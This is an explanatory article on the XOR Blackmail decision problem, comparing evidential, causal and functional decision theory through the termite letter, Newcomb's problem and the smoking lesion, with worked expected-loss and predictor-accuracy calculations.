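# XOR Blackmail: a decision problem in which reading a letter lowers the expected payoff

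## What is the XOR Blackmail problem?

XOR Blackmail is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose under uncertainty. An honest stranger who is good at predicting people writes to a homeowner and asks for money. The letter contains no lies or threats, and paying would neither repair nor protect her house. According to one of the two leading theories of rational choice, she should still pay. Two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the theory behind safe AI, devised the case as an argument against that theory. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) contains an early version, with a trading program in place of the homeowner.

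### The letter and the rule for sending it

The termite story below follows *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a 2020 paper by the philosopher Ben Levinstein and Nate Soares. A woman hears a rumour that termites have infested her house. If the rumour is true, the damage will cost her $1,000,000, and she does not know whether it is true. A predictor does know. This predictor is greedy, forecasts people's behaviour accurately and has a strong reputation for honesty. Having found out about the termites, the predictor drafts a letter asking for $1,000, works out what the woman would do if she received it, and sends it only if exactly one of these statements holds:

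1. There are no termites, and she will pay the $1,000 on receiving the letter.
2. There are termites, and she will not pay on receiving the letter.

The letter states this rule, so the woman knows it as well as the predictor does. She does not learn which of the two statements is true. Should she pay when the letter arrives?

Programmers abbreviate "exclusive or" as "XOR". It means that exactly one of two claims is true, whereas an ordinary "or" also allows both. The letter's two numbered statements could never both be true anyway, since a house cannot both have termites and be free of them. The XOR in the name instead joins two simpler claims, that you will pay and that you have termites, and the letter as a whole says that exactly one of them is true.

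| | No termites | Termites |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay if the letter came | Letter comes | No letter |
| She would refuse if the letter came | No letter | Letter comes |

The forecast is about what she would do if the letter came, so it makes sense even in the two cells where no letter comes. Each row of the table therefore describes a policy, a rule that fixes what an agent does for each thing she might observe. An agent who would pay if the letter came is a payer, and one who would keep her money is a refuser. If the predictor makes no mistakes, a payer gets the letter only when her house is sound, and a refuser gets it only when her house has termites.

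Levinstein and Soares stress in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that people's willingness to pay such letters does not change the rate of infestation, so termites turn up equally often whichever row the woman belongs to. Paying seems attractive when one looks only at the cells where a letter comes. Once she has the letter, she knows she is in one of those two cells, and she would naturally rather be in the one where she pays, because it has no termites.

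The strength of this reasoning depends on how accurate the predictor is. The 2020 paper describes the predictor only as accurate, and it gives no probability that the rumour is true. Soares and Fallenstein assume a perfect predictor in their version for simplicity. If the predictor in the termite case were also perfect, a woman who had read the letter could be certain that her house was free of termites if she paid and infested if she refused.

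### Is it blackmail?

An ordinary blackmailer threatens that something bad will happen unless the victim pays. The predictor makes no such threat. It did not put the termites in the house and will not remove them for $1,000, and a homeowner who throws the letter away suffers only whatever damage termites had already done. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked with Soares on decision theory, objects to the name because people do not normally understand blackmail this way. He calls the case the termite dilemma, but the older name is still in use.

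Soares and Fallenstein also describe a case that does involve a threat. A researcher plants a computer virus that will crash the market within a day, costing the researcher and a wealthy trading program at least $150 million each. Only a payment of $100 million from the program will stop it. The researcher is cautious and plants the virus only when quite sure that the program will pay. Once the virus is in place, paying averts the loss, but a reputation for refusing is even better for the program because the researcher then never plants the virus. In the termite story, paying does not avert the damage, and a woman known to refuse has termites just as often as her neighbours.

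### Two theories of choice, and Newcomb's problem

Decision theorists usually rank acts by expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own lights, and in these stories one dollar counts as one unit of it. The expected utility of an act *a* is the average of the utilities *u* that it might lead to, each weighted by the probability *P* that the agent gives to the state of the world *s* in question:

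$$EU(a)=\sum_{s}P(s)\,u(a,s)$$

This works without trouble as long as the states have nothing to do with the acts. When the two go together, someone has to decide which probability belongs in the formula. One candidate is the conditional probability of the state given the act, which is the share of the act's total probability that falls on cases where the state also holds:

$$P(s\mid a)=\frac{P(s\text{ and }a)}{P(a)}$$

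Evidential decision theory (EDT) puts that number in as the weight:

$$EU_{\text{EDT}}(a)=\sum_{s}P(s\mid a)\,u(a,s)$$

In plain words, the agent should choose the act that would be the best news to learn she had done. Causal decision theory (CDT) holds that she should choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. One common way to write it borrows a symbol from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

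$$EU_{\text{CDT}}(a)=\sum_{s}P(s\mid \mathrm{do}(a))\,u(a,s)$$

The "do" means that one imagines intervening to set the act to *a*, while leaving unchanged everything the act does not cause. If the agent has no influence over a state, CDT weights that state by its ordinary probability *P*(*s*), however strongly the state and the act are correlated.

*Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) shows that the formal difference between evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) is small. Both theories count what an act would bring about, but EDT also lets the weights on facts causally upstream of the act depend on which act is chosen, while CDT keeps those weights fixed.

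In 1960, the physicist William Newcomb invented the standard example in which the two theories lead to different choices. The agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. She may take only the opaque box or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and has left it empty if it predicted that she would take both.

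| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Wolfgang Schwarz works the sums in a textbook chapter, *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*. Suppose the agent is 95% confident that the million is there if she takes one box, and 5% confident that it is there if she takes both. EDT then gives:

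$$EU_{\text{EDT}}(\text{one box})=0.95\times 1{,}000{,}000+0.05\times 0=950{,}000$$

$$EU_{\text{EDT}}(\text{both})=0.05\times 1{,}001{,}000+0.95\times 1{,}000=51{,}000$$

So EDT recommends taking one box, by a wide margin. CDT doesn't use the 95% and the 5% in its calculation, because nothing she does now can change what is in a closed box. If *p* is the probability that the million is there, taking one box is worth 1,000,000 × *p*, and taking both is worth 1,000 more. CDT therefore recommends taking both boxes for any value of *p*.

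People who favour taking one box point out that those who did so nearly always left with a million, while those who took both nearly always left with a thousand. People who favour taking both answer that the poorer group never had a million available to them. Schwarz adds an argument for taking both, in which an imaginary friend has seen inside the opaque box and will signal which choice pays better. The friend will signal "both" whether the box is empty or full. The agent knows this in advance, so she may as well take both boxes without the signal. Philosophers have argued over the problem for more than fifty years without settling it.

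Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed a third rule, functional decision theory (FDT), in *Functional Decision Theory*. Under FDT, an agent should choose the output of her decision procedure that gives the best results, counting everywhere someone runs or predicts that procedure. Newcomb's predictor uses a model of her reasoning, so FDT recommends taking one box, as EDT does, but for a different reason.

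In XOR Blackmail the theories line up differently: EDT says to pay, and both CDT and FDT say to refuse.

### Why the critics of EDT wanted a new case

In 1981, long before XOR Blackmail, the philosopher David Lewis charged EDT with "an irrational policy of managing the news". An agent who follows EDT will pick an act for what it indicates about the world, even if the act does nothing to make the world that way. Lewis had Newcomb's problem in mind, but the charge is hard to establish there because many philosophers think that taking one box is correct. Isaacs and Levinstein also argue that FDT recommends one box for reasons that have nothing to do with good news, so the recommendation alone doesn't show that a theory manages the news. A stronger objection would use a case in which EDT gives plainly bad advice and its rivals do not.

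For decades the usual candidate was the smoking lesion, which the philosopher Brian Skyrms put forward in 1980. In this problem, smoking is harmless but correlated with lung cancer, because a hidden lesion causes both. People with the lesion love to smoke, and 99% of them develop a fatal cancer, compared with 1% of people without it. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. CDT recommends smoking, since she enjoys it and it does her no harm. EDT seems to recommend abstaining, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. With these stakes, even weak evidence would be enough, since EDT favors abstaining whenever the chance of cancer is more than a tenth of a percentage point higher given smoking than given abstaining.

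The advice not to smoke looks foolish in a way that taking one box does not. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the contrast by imagining that a follower of CDT is offered two binding commitments. She eagerly accepts a commitment to take one box that takes effect before Newcomb's predictor makes the forecast, because it causes the million to be there. She turns down a commitment not to smoke that takes effect before the cancer spreads, because it would deprive her of the pleasure of smoking without changing her chance of cancer.

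But the smoking case is a flawed counterexample to EDT, because the lesion works through a desire that the agent can notice. If she feels a strong craving for a cigarette, the craving is already evidence that she has the lesion, and giving in to it tells her nothing more. Her probability of cancer is then the same whether she smokes or abstains, so EDT no longer gives her a reason to abstain. Philosophers call this reply the tickle defence, and Ellery Eells developed it in the 1980s. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that it yields a version of EDT under which the agent smokes, but they observe that under the same version she takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

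Fallenstein had long been uneasy about resting the case against EDT on this example, because an AI system would know its own utility function and therefore whether it valued smoking (or whatever goal stood in for smoking). Once it took that into account, it would choose correctly.

### From a trading program to a house with termites

Fallenstein and Soares therefore looked for a case in which knowing one's own desires would not help. Fallenstein published the result on a research forum and at first called it a way to "money-pump" agents who follow EDT. A money pump is usually a scheme that leads someone around a loop of preferences and charges them a little at each step, which is not quite what happens here. In a reply on the page *All of Benya_Fallenstein's Comments + Replies*, Fallenstein admitted to not having thought much about the term and reported replacing it with "way to get EDT agents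 to pay you for managing the news for them".

The rule for sending the message came from an earlier puzzle of Fallenstein's, in the post *The sin of updating when you can change whether you exist*. A powerful predictor wakes a sleeper in the year 2100 and may hand over a button that, if pressed, kills the sleeper and some friends slowly and painfully. The predictor hands over the button only if either humanity has flourished and the sleeper will press it, or humanity has wiped itself out and the sleeper will not. Pressing the button would therefore be good news about humanity, but the deaths would be pointless because humanity's fate does not depend on whether the sleeper presses it.

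The forum post made the stakes financial, as did the later paper by Soares and Fallenstein, which calls the case "Evidential Blackmail". An artificial agent has grown rich playing the stock market. There are rumours about the chief executive of a company it has invested in, and the agent puts the chance of a ruinous scandal at 0.4%. If the scandal is real, the agent will lose $150 million. A researcher known for honesty has the agent's source code, which makes the ability to predict its choice less mysterious than in the termite story. The researcher finds out whether there is a scandal, then sends a message asking for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will not pay. Under EDT, the agent compares losing $100 million with losing $150 million, and pays.

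Fallenstein noted on the forum that the researcher could have tried to sell the agent the facts about the scandal. The agent would not have paid much for them, because the expected loss from the scandal is only 0.4% of $150 million, or $600,000. The researcher gets more than 160 times that sum by sending the message, and the payment does not change the agent's risk of a scandal.

Soares and Fallenstein say that Eells's defence does not apply here. Knowing one's own desires at least helps less than it does in the smoking case, where a lesion shapes the agent's desires and her desires are therefore evidence about the lesion. A trading program may know its own goals perfectly and still learn nothing from them about a chief executive's private conduct. The link between paying and the absence of a scandal comes from the researcher's rule for sending the message. However, knowing one's goals is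 weaker than knowing what one is about to decide, and EDT would be easier to defend for an agent who already knew her decision.

Yudkowsky and Soares introduced the termite version in 2017, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* used it three years later. This version replaced the trading program with a homeowner and lowered the demand from two thirds of what the scandal would cost to a thousandth of what the termites would cost. To a homeowner holding the letter, $1,000 must look like a very cheap way to find out that her house is sound.

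## What does it cost to be an agent who pays?

A reader of *Cheating Death in Damascus* sent Soares some doubts about the problem, and MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) published an edited version of the exchange. Never paying seemed to the reader like the best strategy at the outset, but paying seemed better for someone who was going to get the letter. The reader wanted to set a definite probability of termites before any letter came and see whether an agent could change her strategy without changing that probability. Soares compared the two policies in words and left the chance of termites as "XX%", though filling in the number takes only a few lines of algebra.

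### Payers and refusers under a perfect predictor

Let *p* be the chance of termites, *L* the damage they do and *c* the payment. Suppose that the predictor never makes a mistake. A payer with termites gets no letter and loses *L*. A payer with a sound house gets the letter and loses *c*. Weighting each loss by its probability gives:

$$\text{payer's expected loss}=pL+(1-p)c$$

A refuser with termites gets the letter, keeps her money and loses *L* anyway. A refuser with a sound house hears nothing and loses nothing:

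$$\text{refuser's expected loss}=pL$$

Being a payer therefore costs (1 − *p*)*c*. In the termite story, Yudkowsky and Soares set the damage at $1,000,000 and the demand at $1,000 but do not give a value for *p*. If we assume for illustration that *p* is 10%, the payer expects to lose 0.1 × $1,000,000 + 0.9 × $1,000, which is $100,900. The refuser expects to lose $100,000, so the policy of paying costs $900.

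| | Letter comes | No letter comes |
|---|---|---|
| Payer | −*c* = −$1,000 (90% of the time) | −*L* = −$1,000,000 (10% of the time) |
| Refuser | −*L* = −$1,000,000 (10% of the time) | $0 (90% of the time) |

The payer does far better than the refuser in the column where the letter comes, but only because her million-dollar loss falls in the other column. A payer gets the letter nine times in ten and a refuser one time in ten, so it is a mistake to compare the rows one column at a time and then average the differences.

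Soares described the same table as a choice between two pairs of possible worlds, with each policy making only one pair possible. In both pairs, the world with termites has probability *p*. So the answer to the correspondent is yes, an agent can switch policies without changing the chance of termites, and the switch changes only which houses get letters.

The cost does not depend on the damage *L*. If termites were ten times as destructive, the payer would still be $900 behind on average. The cost is highest when termites are rare, because that is when a payer is most likely to get the letter. A payer who is almost sure that her house is sound gives up almost the whole $1,000 on average.

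Disliking risk wouldn't justify the woman's paying either. People sensibly buy insurance that costs more than it returns on average because it pays out when things go badly, but the $1,000 buys no such protection. A payer is exactly as badly off as a refuser if her house has termites, and $1,000 worse off if it doesn't.

The predictor collects what payers lose. Yudkowsky, writing as EY in *termite dilemma*, imagines the predictor checking buildings around town for termites and sending a letter to every follower of EDT who has none and can afford the $1,000. With a thousand payers and a 10% rate of infestation, the predictor sends 900 letters and collects $900,000. Letters to refusers bring in nothing, though the predictor might send some to maintain its credibility. Yudkowsky counts such a letter as a free warning for a refuser who has termites. The calculations above give the warning no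 value, since they fix the damage at *L* whether or not she learns of the termites early. If early notice did save money, the gap between the policies would widen, because payers with termites never get the notice.

Paying raises the expected loss far more in the earlier version, with the trading program. With Soares and Fallenstein's figures, a program that refuses to pay expects to lose only $0.6 million, from the risk of a scandal. A program that pays expects to lose the same $0.6 million plus 0.996 × $100 million, about $100.2 million in all. The payer's expected loss is 167 times the refuser's, while in the termite story it is less than 1% larger.

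*XOR Blackmail* (Melas Kyriazi, 2023), a set of lecture notes on a Harvard mathematics site, provides an independent check using a 10% chance of termites, a removal cost of 100 and a demand of 10. The notes give probability tables for the letter given the termites and the agent's policy, for the payment given the letter, and for the resulting payoff. Under each policy, only two of the eight combinations of termites, letter and payment have nonzero probability. The expected payoffs are −19 for paying and −10 for refusing, which match the formulas above.

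| Version | Chance of the bad event | Damage | Demand | Payer's expected loss | Refuser's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termites | 10% | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $100,900 | $100,000 |
| Trading program | 0.4% | $150 million | $100 million | $100.2 million | $0.6 million |
| Melas Kyriazi | 10% | 100 | 10 | 19 | 10 |

Melas Kyriazi then adds the letter to what the agent knows, and the expected payoff of paying rises from −19 to −10. A payer who has the letter has no termites, so she loses only the payment. By the same tables, a refuser who has the letter has an expected payoff of −100. Refusing ranked higher before the letter, but paying now does, so EDT pays.

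### When the predictor makes mistakes

Yudkowsky and Soares assume an infallible predictor in the termite story and say that replacing it with a fallible one is a trivial exercise. It is easy, but the result depends heavily on the numbers used.

Let the predictor be right with probability *r*, whether the woman is a payer or a refuser and whether or not she has termites. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, makes a similar assumption for Newcomb's problem, where the predictor is equally accurate about people who take one box and people who take two. High overall accuracy would not be enough. Suppose that 95% of the homeowners in a town would refuse, and a forecaster predicts refusal for everybody. The forecaster is right 95% of the time, yet the letters go to exactly the infested houses, so a homeowner who gets one learns that she has termites whether or not she pays.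 Neal credits the philosopher Isaac Levi with noticing that a predictor can have high overall accuracy without being accurate about both groups.

The letter's wording also has a small problem if the predictor can make mistakes. If it mistakes a refuser with a sound house for a payer, it sends her a letter, she keeps her money, and neither of the letter's two statements is true. An honest but fallible predictor would have to write "I predict that you will pay" instead of "you will pay". The rule for sending the letter stays the same, except that it now refers to the predicted choice instead of the actual one.

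Suppose there are 1,000 payers and 1,000 refusers, with *p* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.9. In each group, 100 people have termites and 900 do not, and the predictor predicts 90% of them correctly.

| | Termites, letter | Termites, no letter | Sound house, letter | Sound house, no letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 payers | 10 | 90 | 810 | 90 |
| 1,000 refusers | 90 | 10 | 90 | 810 |

Of the 820 payers who get a letter, 10 have termites, which is 1.2%. Of the 180 refusers who get one, 90 have termites, which is 50%. In general:

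$$P(\text{termites}\mid\text{letter, pay})=\frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r)+(1-p)r}$$

$$P(\text{termites}\mid\text{letter, refuse})=\frac{pr}{pr+(1-p)(1-r)}$$

The journal version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* states only that termites are less likely given paying than given refusing, not by how much. With these numbers, the difference is nearly 49 percentage points. A woman holding the letter therefore compares an expected loss of about $13,200 if she pays ($1,000 plus a 1.2% chance of losing $1 million) with one of $500,000 if she refuses.

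The ten payers in the first column lose $1,001,000 each, because they have termites and pay as well. A perfect predictor never lets that happen. Nobody in the table has saved anything by paying, and the policy is still a bad one in advance. No policy changes the chance of termites, so the expected loss from any policy at all is:

$$\text{expected loss}=pL+c\times P(\text{the letter comes and she pays})$$

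For a payer who faces a fallible predictor, the probability on the right is just her chance of getting a letter:

$$\text{cost of paying}=c\,[(1-p)r+p(1-r)]$$

That is 82% of $1,000, or $820. It is less than the $900 she would lose to a perfect predictor, because an imperfect predictor sometimes fails to write to a payer whose house has no termites. Such a predictor also mistakenly writes to some payers with termites, but fewer payers have them. If the predictor were right only half the time, half of all payers would get the letter and the policy would cost $500.

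Payers with letters do much better than refusers with letters, but payers as a whole do worse because payers without letters do much worse than refusers without letters. Of the 180 payers without letters, half have termites, compared with only 10 of the 820 refusers without letters. When everyone is counted, payers lose $100,820 on average and refusers lose $100,000.

### How accurate must the predictor be?

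With the letter in hand, paying has the smaller expected loss if it goes with a big enough drop in the chance of termites. The drop has to be worth more than the payment:

$$P(\text{termites}\mid\text{letter, refuse})-P(\text{termites}\mid\text{letter, pay})>\frac{c}{L}$$

To turn this into a condition on accuracy, write *b* for a payer's chance of getting a letter, (1 − *p*)*r* + *p*(1 − *r*). A refuser's chance is then exactly 1 − *b*, and putting the two probabilities over a common denominator gives:

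$$\frac{p(1-p)(2r-1)}{b(1-b)}>\frac{c}{L}$$

When *r* is one half, the left side is zero, because the forecast is unrelated to what she would do. Paying becomes attractive at some value of *r* above one half.

The case *p* = 0.5 is the simplest. Half of all payers get letters, so *b* is also one half, and the left side shrinks to 2*r* − 1. The condition becomes:

$$r>\frac{1}{2}+\frac{c}{2L}$$

In the termite story, *c*/*L* is one thousandth, so the predictor must be right more than 50.05% of the time. The standard Newcomb's problem has the same threshold, because taking one box gives up a sure $1,000 for a chance at $1,000,000. Neal uses this to argue that a Newcomb experiment needs no science fiction, since a predictor with 51% accuracy is enough for EDT to recommend taking one box.

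Soares told the correspondent in the MIRI exchange that XOR Blackmail "goes through fine" at 99% accuracy, and probably even at 51% if termites cost enough more than paying does. With a demand of $1,000 and damage of $1,000,000, 51% is enough as long as the chance of termites is between about 1.3% and 98.7%. Outside that range, the homeowner is already so sure whether she has termites that a barely informative forecast changes her estimate too little to justify paying $1,000.

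Soares's condition includes only the gap between the two costs, but the rarity of the bad event also matters. Solving the inequality above gives the thresholds below.

| Version | Chance of the bad event | Demand as a share of the damage | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termites | 50% | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| Termites | 10% | 0.1% | 50.14% |
| Termites | 0.1% | 0.1% | 62% |
| Melas Kyriazi | 10% | 10% | 63% |
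| Trading program | 0.4% | 67% | 99.8% |

The trading program's case is very different from the others. Suppose there are a million programs that would refuse, of which 4,000 face a scandal and 996,000 do not. The demand of $100 million is two thirds of the damage, so paying looks like the smaller loss only if at least two thirds of the refusing programs that get the message face a scandal. The researcher must therefore send at least twice as many messages to programs with a scandal as to programs without one. But programs without a scandal are 249 times as common, and each one the researcher mistakes for a payer also gets a message. The researcher can make only about one mistake in 500 forecasts.

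If the researcher were 99% accurate, 3,960 refusing programs with a scandal and 9,960 without one would get the message. A program that got the message and refused would have a 28% chance of a scandal and an expected loss of about $43 million, while paying would cost it more than $100 million. So even a follower of EDT would refuse to pay, although most people would consider 99% accuracy superb.

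Soares and Fallenstein's version needs a perfect predictor, or something very close to one, because otherwise EDT gives the same advice as its rivals. The accuracy has to be this high because the demand is large and the scandal is rare. If the researcher demanded only a thousandth of the damage, with everything else unchanged, about 53% accuracy would be enough for EDT to recommend paying. If the demand stayed at two thirds of the damage but the chance of a scandal were 50%, the researcher would need about 83% accuracy. The later version, which replaces the trading program with a house that may have termites, therefore works with a much less accurate predictor, as long as the chance of termites is not tiny.

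A real forecaster might be better at recognising payers than refusers, and Neal notes that one can let the two accuracies differ in Newcomb's problem. For the trading program in XOR Blackmail, nearly all of the 99.8% requirement falls on forecasts about refusers, because their accuracy determines how strongly a refusal indicates a scandal. Accuracy about payers matters much less, since scandals are so rare that a payment indicates there is no scandal even if the researcher is poor at spotting payers.

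### Paying some of the time

An agent might hope to do better by mixing the two policies. Let her pay with probability *q* if the letter comes, using a coin or some mental equivalent, and suppose that the predictor foresees how the coin will land. *Cheating Death in Damascus* uses a coin of this kind in another problem and calls it pseudo-random: the person flipping it can find no pattern beyond how often it lands heads, but the predictor knows each result in advance. With probability *q* the coin makes her a payer, and otherwise it makes her a refuser, so her expected loss is the weighted average of theirs:

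$$q\,[pL+(1-p)c]+(1-q)\,pL=pL+(1-p)qc$$

The agent's expected loss rises linearly with *q* and is lowest at *q* = 0. In the termite story with *p* = 0.1, each percentage point added to *q* adds $9 to her expected loss. The coin in Melas Kyriazi's notes is fair, and whether the agent gets the letter depends on how it lands. Before the flip, her expected loss is 14.5, halfway between the payer's 19 and the refuser's 10.

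Randomising does help against some predictors. In a problem that *Cheating Death in Damascus* takes from the philosopher Arif Ahmed, Death predicts which of two cities a traveller will be in, waits there, and kills her if she comes. For a dollar, she can buy a truly random coin that Death cannot predict, which gives her an even chance of surviving. Neal finds a case for randomising in Newcomb's problem too, when the predictor works by running several unreliable simulations of the participant. In both problems the prediction affects whether the agent gets something she badly wants, her life or the million, whereas in XOR Blackmail it affects only whether she gets a letter, which is worth nothing to her unless it contains information she can use.

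Hiding the coin from the predictor would therefore save her some money but would not make paying worthwhile. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, model a Newcomb predictor that responds to the probability in an agent's policy and not to the outcome of the draw. Suppose that the termite predictor worked in a similar way and forecast "pay" with probability *q*, independently of how her own coin landed. The general formula for the expected loss then becomes:

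$$pL+qc\,[(1-p)q+p(1-q)]$$

If she flipped a fair coin to decide whether to pay, and the chance of termites were 10%, she would get the letter half the time and pay half of those times, which would cost her $250 on average. If the predictor could foresee the coin flip, the same policy would cost her $450 on average. Always refusing would cost her nothing with either predictor.

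## Why does evidential decision theory tell the agent to pay?

A follower of EDT can accept that payers lose more on average than refusers and still pay when the letter comes. EDT ranks acts by what the agent knows at the moment of choosing, and by then she knows that the letter has arrived. With a perfect predictor, the chance of termites is then 0 if she pays and 1 if she refuses, and EDT's formula gives:

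$$EU_{\text{EDT}}(\text{pay})=0\times(-1{,}001{,}000)+1\times(-1{,}000)=-1{,}000$$

$$EU_{\text{EDT}}(\text{refuse})=1\times(-1{,}000{,}000)+0\times 0=-1{,}000{,}000$$

Under EDT, the expected payoff of paying is $999,000 higher than that of refusing. *Exploiting EDT* (Benya_Fallenstein, 2014), the forum post that introduced the problem, attributes the payment to the same mechanism that makes EDT agents take one box in Newcomb's problem. MIRI's *New paper* (2017), which announced *Cheating Death in Damascus*, counts Newcomb's problem among EDT's successes and XOR Blackmail as a failure.

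One might expect the answer to depend on how well the woman knows herself. Let *m* be the probability she gave, before any letter came, to being a payer. The letter alone then tells her this much about her house:

$$P(\text{termites}\mid\text{letter})=\frac{p(1-m)}{p(1-m)+(1-p)m}$$

| Her earlier probability of being a payer | Chance of termites, given the letter | Given the letter, if she pays | Given the letter, if she refuses |
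|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| 50% | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 0% | 100% |

The figures assume a 10% chance of termites before the letter. The letter alarms a woman who expected to refuse and reassures one who expected to pay. EDT doesn't use the second column once she considers a particular act, and the values in the last two columns don't change from row to row. So it recommends paying in every row, even to a woman who was 99% sure that she would refuse.

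### Why paying has no hold over the termites

EDT relies on a real correlation between paying and not having termites, but that correlation exists only among people who hold letters. Suppose there are 1,000 payers and 1,000 refusers, and a tenth of the houses in each group have termites. Among the people with letters, none of the payers have termites and all of the refusers do. The correlation disappears when all 2,000 people are counted, because termites are equally common in both groups.

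Many staircase lamps work in a similar way. They have a switch at each end and are on only when exactly one switch is up. Suppose someone upstairs sets one switch and you set the other. If the lamp is on, you can correctly infer from your switch being up that the upstairs switch is down. But if you now flick your switch, the upstairs switch stays down and the lamp goes out.

The agent's policy and the presence of termites in her house are independent, but together they determine whether she receives the letter. Statisticians call such a common effect a collider, and they warn that looking only at cases where it occurred can produce a correlation between its causes. Here the correlation is perfect, but paying does not affect whether the house has termites, which was settled before the predictor wrote the letter.

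Yudkowsky and Soares say EDT tells the agent to pay because, when she imagines an act, EDT has her carry over every correlation between that act and the world, including those that no mechanism maintains. The mechanism in the termite story affects whether the letter is sent, but not whether there are termites. Whether an agent who understands all this is irrational to pay is disputed.

### The tickle defence

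Eells meant the tickle defence, which answers the smoking case, to cover predictors as well. As Isaacs and Levinstein summarise it, Eells held that the agent's act and the predictor's forecast both arise from her beliefs and desires, and that she can feel the pull of these (the tickle) before she acts. Once she has taken it into account, her act should tell her nothing further about the forecast. In the termite story, the defence needs this equation to hold for both acts:

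$$P(\text{termites}\mid\text{letter, tickle, act})=P(\text{termites}\mid\text{letter, tickle})$$

If it holds, the chance of termites is the same whether she pays or refuses, and EDT has her keep the $1,000.

It does hold for one sort of predictor. Imagine one who can detect which way she leans and forecasts on that basis alone. She notices that she leans towards paying, so she knows that the forecast was "pay". Since the letter came anyway, her house must be sound, and it is sound whether or not she follows her leaning. If she leans towards refusing, she can work out in the same way that she has termites, and paying would only add $1,000 to the bill. EDT recommends refusing in both cases. This is so even if 99% of people act as they lean, which would make the predictor 99% accurate. (The accuracy thresholds for paying assume that the woman has no clue to the forecast besides her own act.)

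But a predictor of this sort is wrong whenever someone acts against her leaning, and the predictor in the termite story is never wrong. If that predictor foresees the act itself, the tickle does not make the equation true. If a woman leans towards paying and then refuses, her refusal shows that the forecast was "refuse" and that she has termites. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the defence does not help her "in the slightest", since she pays even with perfect knowledge of herself.

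The key question is therefore whether the predictor knows anything about her act that she does not. A lesion affects her act only through a craving she can feel, but a predictor who can follow her deliberation to its end knows more about her act than she does while she is still deliberating.

### Ratification

Richard Jeffrey, whose *The Logic of Decision* gave EDT its standard form, tried another way to fix the theory. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, recounts that cases like Newcomb's problem convinced Jeffrey that the act with the highest conditional expected payoff is not always the one to choose. Jeffrey added the requirement that an agent choose only ratifiable acts, which are acts she would still think best once she was sure of choosing them.

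To apply the ratification test, the agent imagines deciding on one act and then doing another, for example because her hand slips. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem she has decided to take one box and the predictor has foreseen this. The opaque box then contains the million, and she would do better by taking both boxes, so taking one box fails the test. If she has decided to take both, the opaque box is empty and taking it alone would get her nothing, so taking both passes. Ratification therefore makes EDT give the same answer as CDT in Newcomb's problem.

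For the termite letter, the result depends on what the predictor foresees:

| What the predictor foresees | Her resolve | Loss if she then pays | Loss if she then refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only her resolve | Pay | $1,000 | $0 |
| Only her resolve | Refuse | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Her act, slips included | Pay | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Her act, slips included | Refuse | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

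If the predictor foresees only her resolve, refusing costs less in both rows, so it is the only ratifiable act and Jeffrey's test saves her the money. If the predictor also foresees her slips, paying is the only ratifiable act. Yudkowsky and Soares have the second kind of predictor in mind when they write that ratification can't save her because she pays even when she knows that she is going to pay. In a footnote they say that in Newcomb's problem both ratification and Eells's defence drive the probability of taking one box to zero. The results differ because their Newcomb predictor errs 1% of the time, while their termite predictor never errs.

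Their conclusion holds even if the predictor misses most slips. In this version, the chance of termites is still 10%, and the predictor always reads her resolve correctly but foresees only one slip in fifty. If she has resolved to pay and considers refusing, the letter could have come because the predictor foresaw this slip and she has termites, or because it missed the slip and she has none. The probability that she has termites is about 0.23%, so refusing has an expected loss of roughly $2,260, and she would rather pay the $1,000. If she has resolved to refuse, refusing means a certain loss of $1,000,000, while paying has an expected loss of about $846,000. She would rather pay in this case too, so paying is the only resolve she would keep.

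If the predictor foresees just one slip in 200, neither paying nor refusing passes the ratification test. A woman resolved to pay expects to lose only about $560 by refusing, so she wants to refuse. A woman resolved to refuse expects to lose about $958,000 by paying, which is less than $1,000,000, so she wants to pay. Isaacs and Levinstein are sceptical of ratification because, as the philosopher Andy Egan and others have pointed out, it can forbid every available act.

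Soares and Fallenstein describe such repairs as letting the agent reconsider after learning what she would otherwise have done, and they judge them largely unsuccessful. The abstract of *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) cites Lewis and Skyrms for the view that attempts to reconcile EDT with CDT have failed, but it also mentions a newer attempt by Simon Huttegger, in which the agent revises her beliefs about her own act as she deliberates. It is hard to see how this would help an agent whose predictor foresees where her deliberation will end, because at every probability of paying strictly between 0 and 1, she still faces a loss of $1,000 if she pays and $1,000,000 if she refuses.

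### An agent who is certain she will refuse

At zero itself the comparison breaks down. For a woman who is certain that she will refuse, the formula for conditional probability gives:

$$P(\text{termites}\mid\text{letter, pay})=\frac{P(\text{termites, letter and pay})}{P(\text{letter and pay})}=\frac{0}{0}$$

If the agent is certain that she will refuse, paying has probability zero, and her expected payoff conditional on paying is undefined. Yudkowsky and Soares's formulation of EDT leaves out any act with probability zero, so she refuses, the only act left. She can infer from the letter that she has termites, and she keeps her $1,000.

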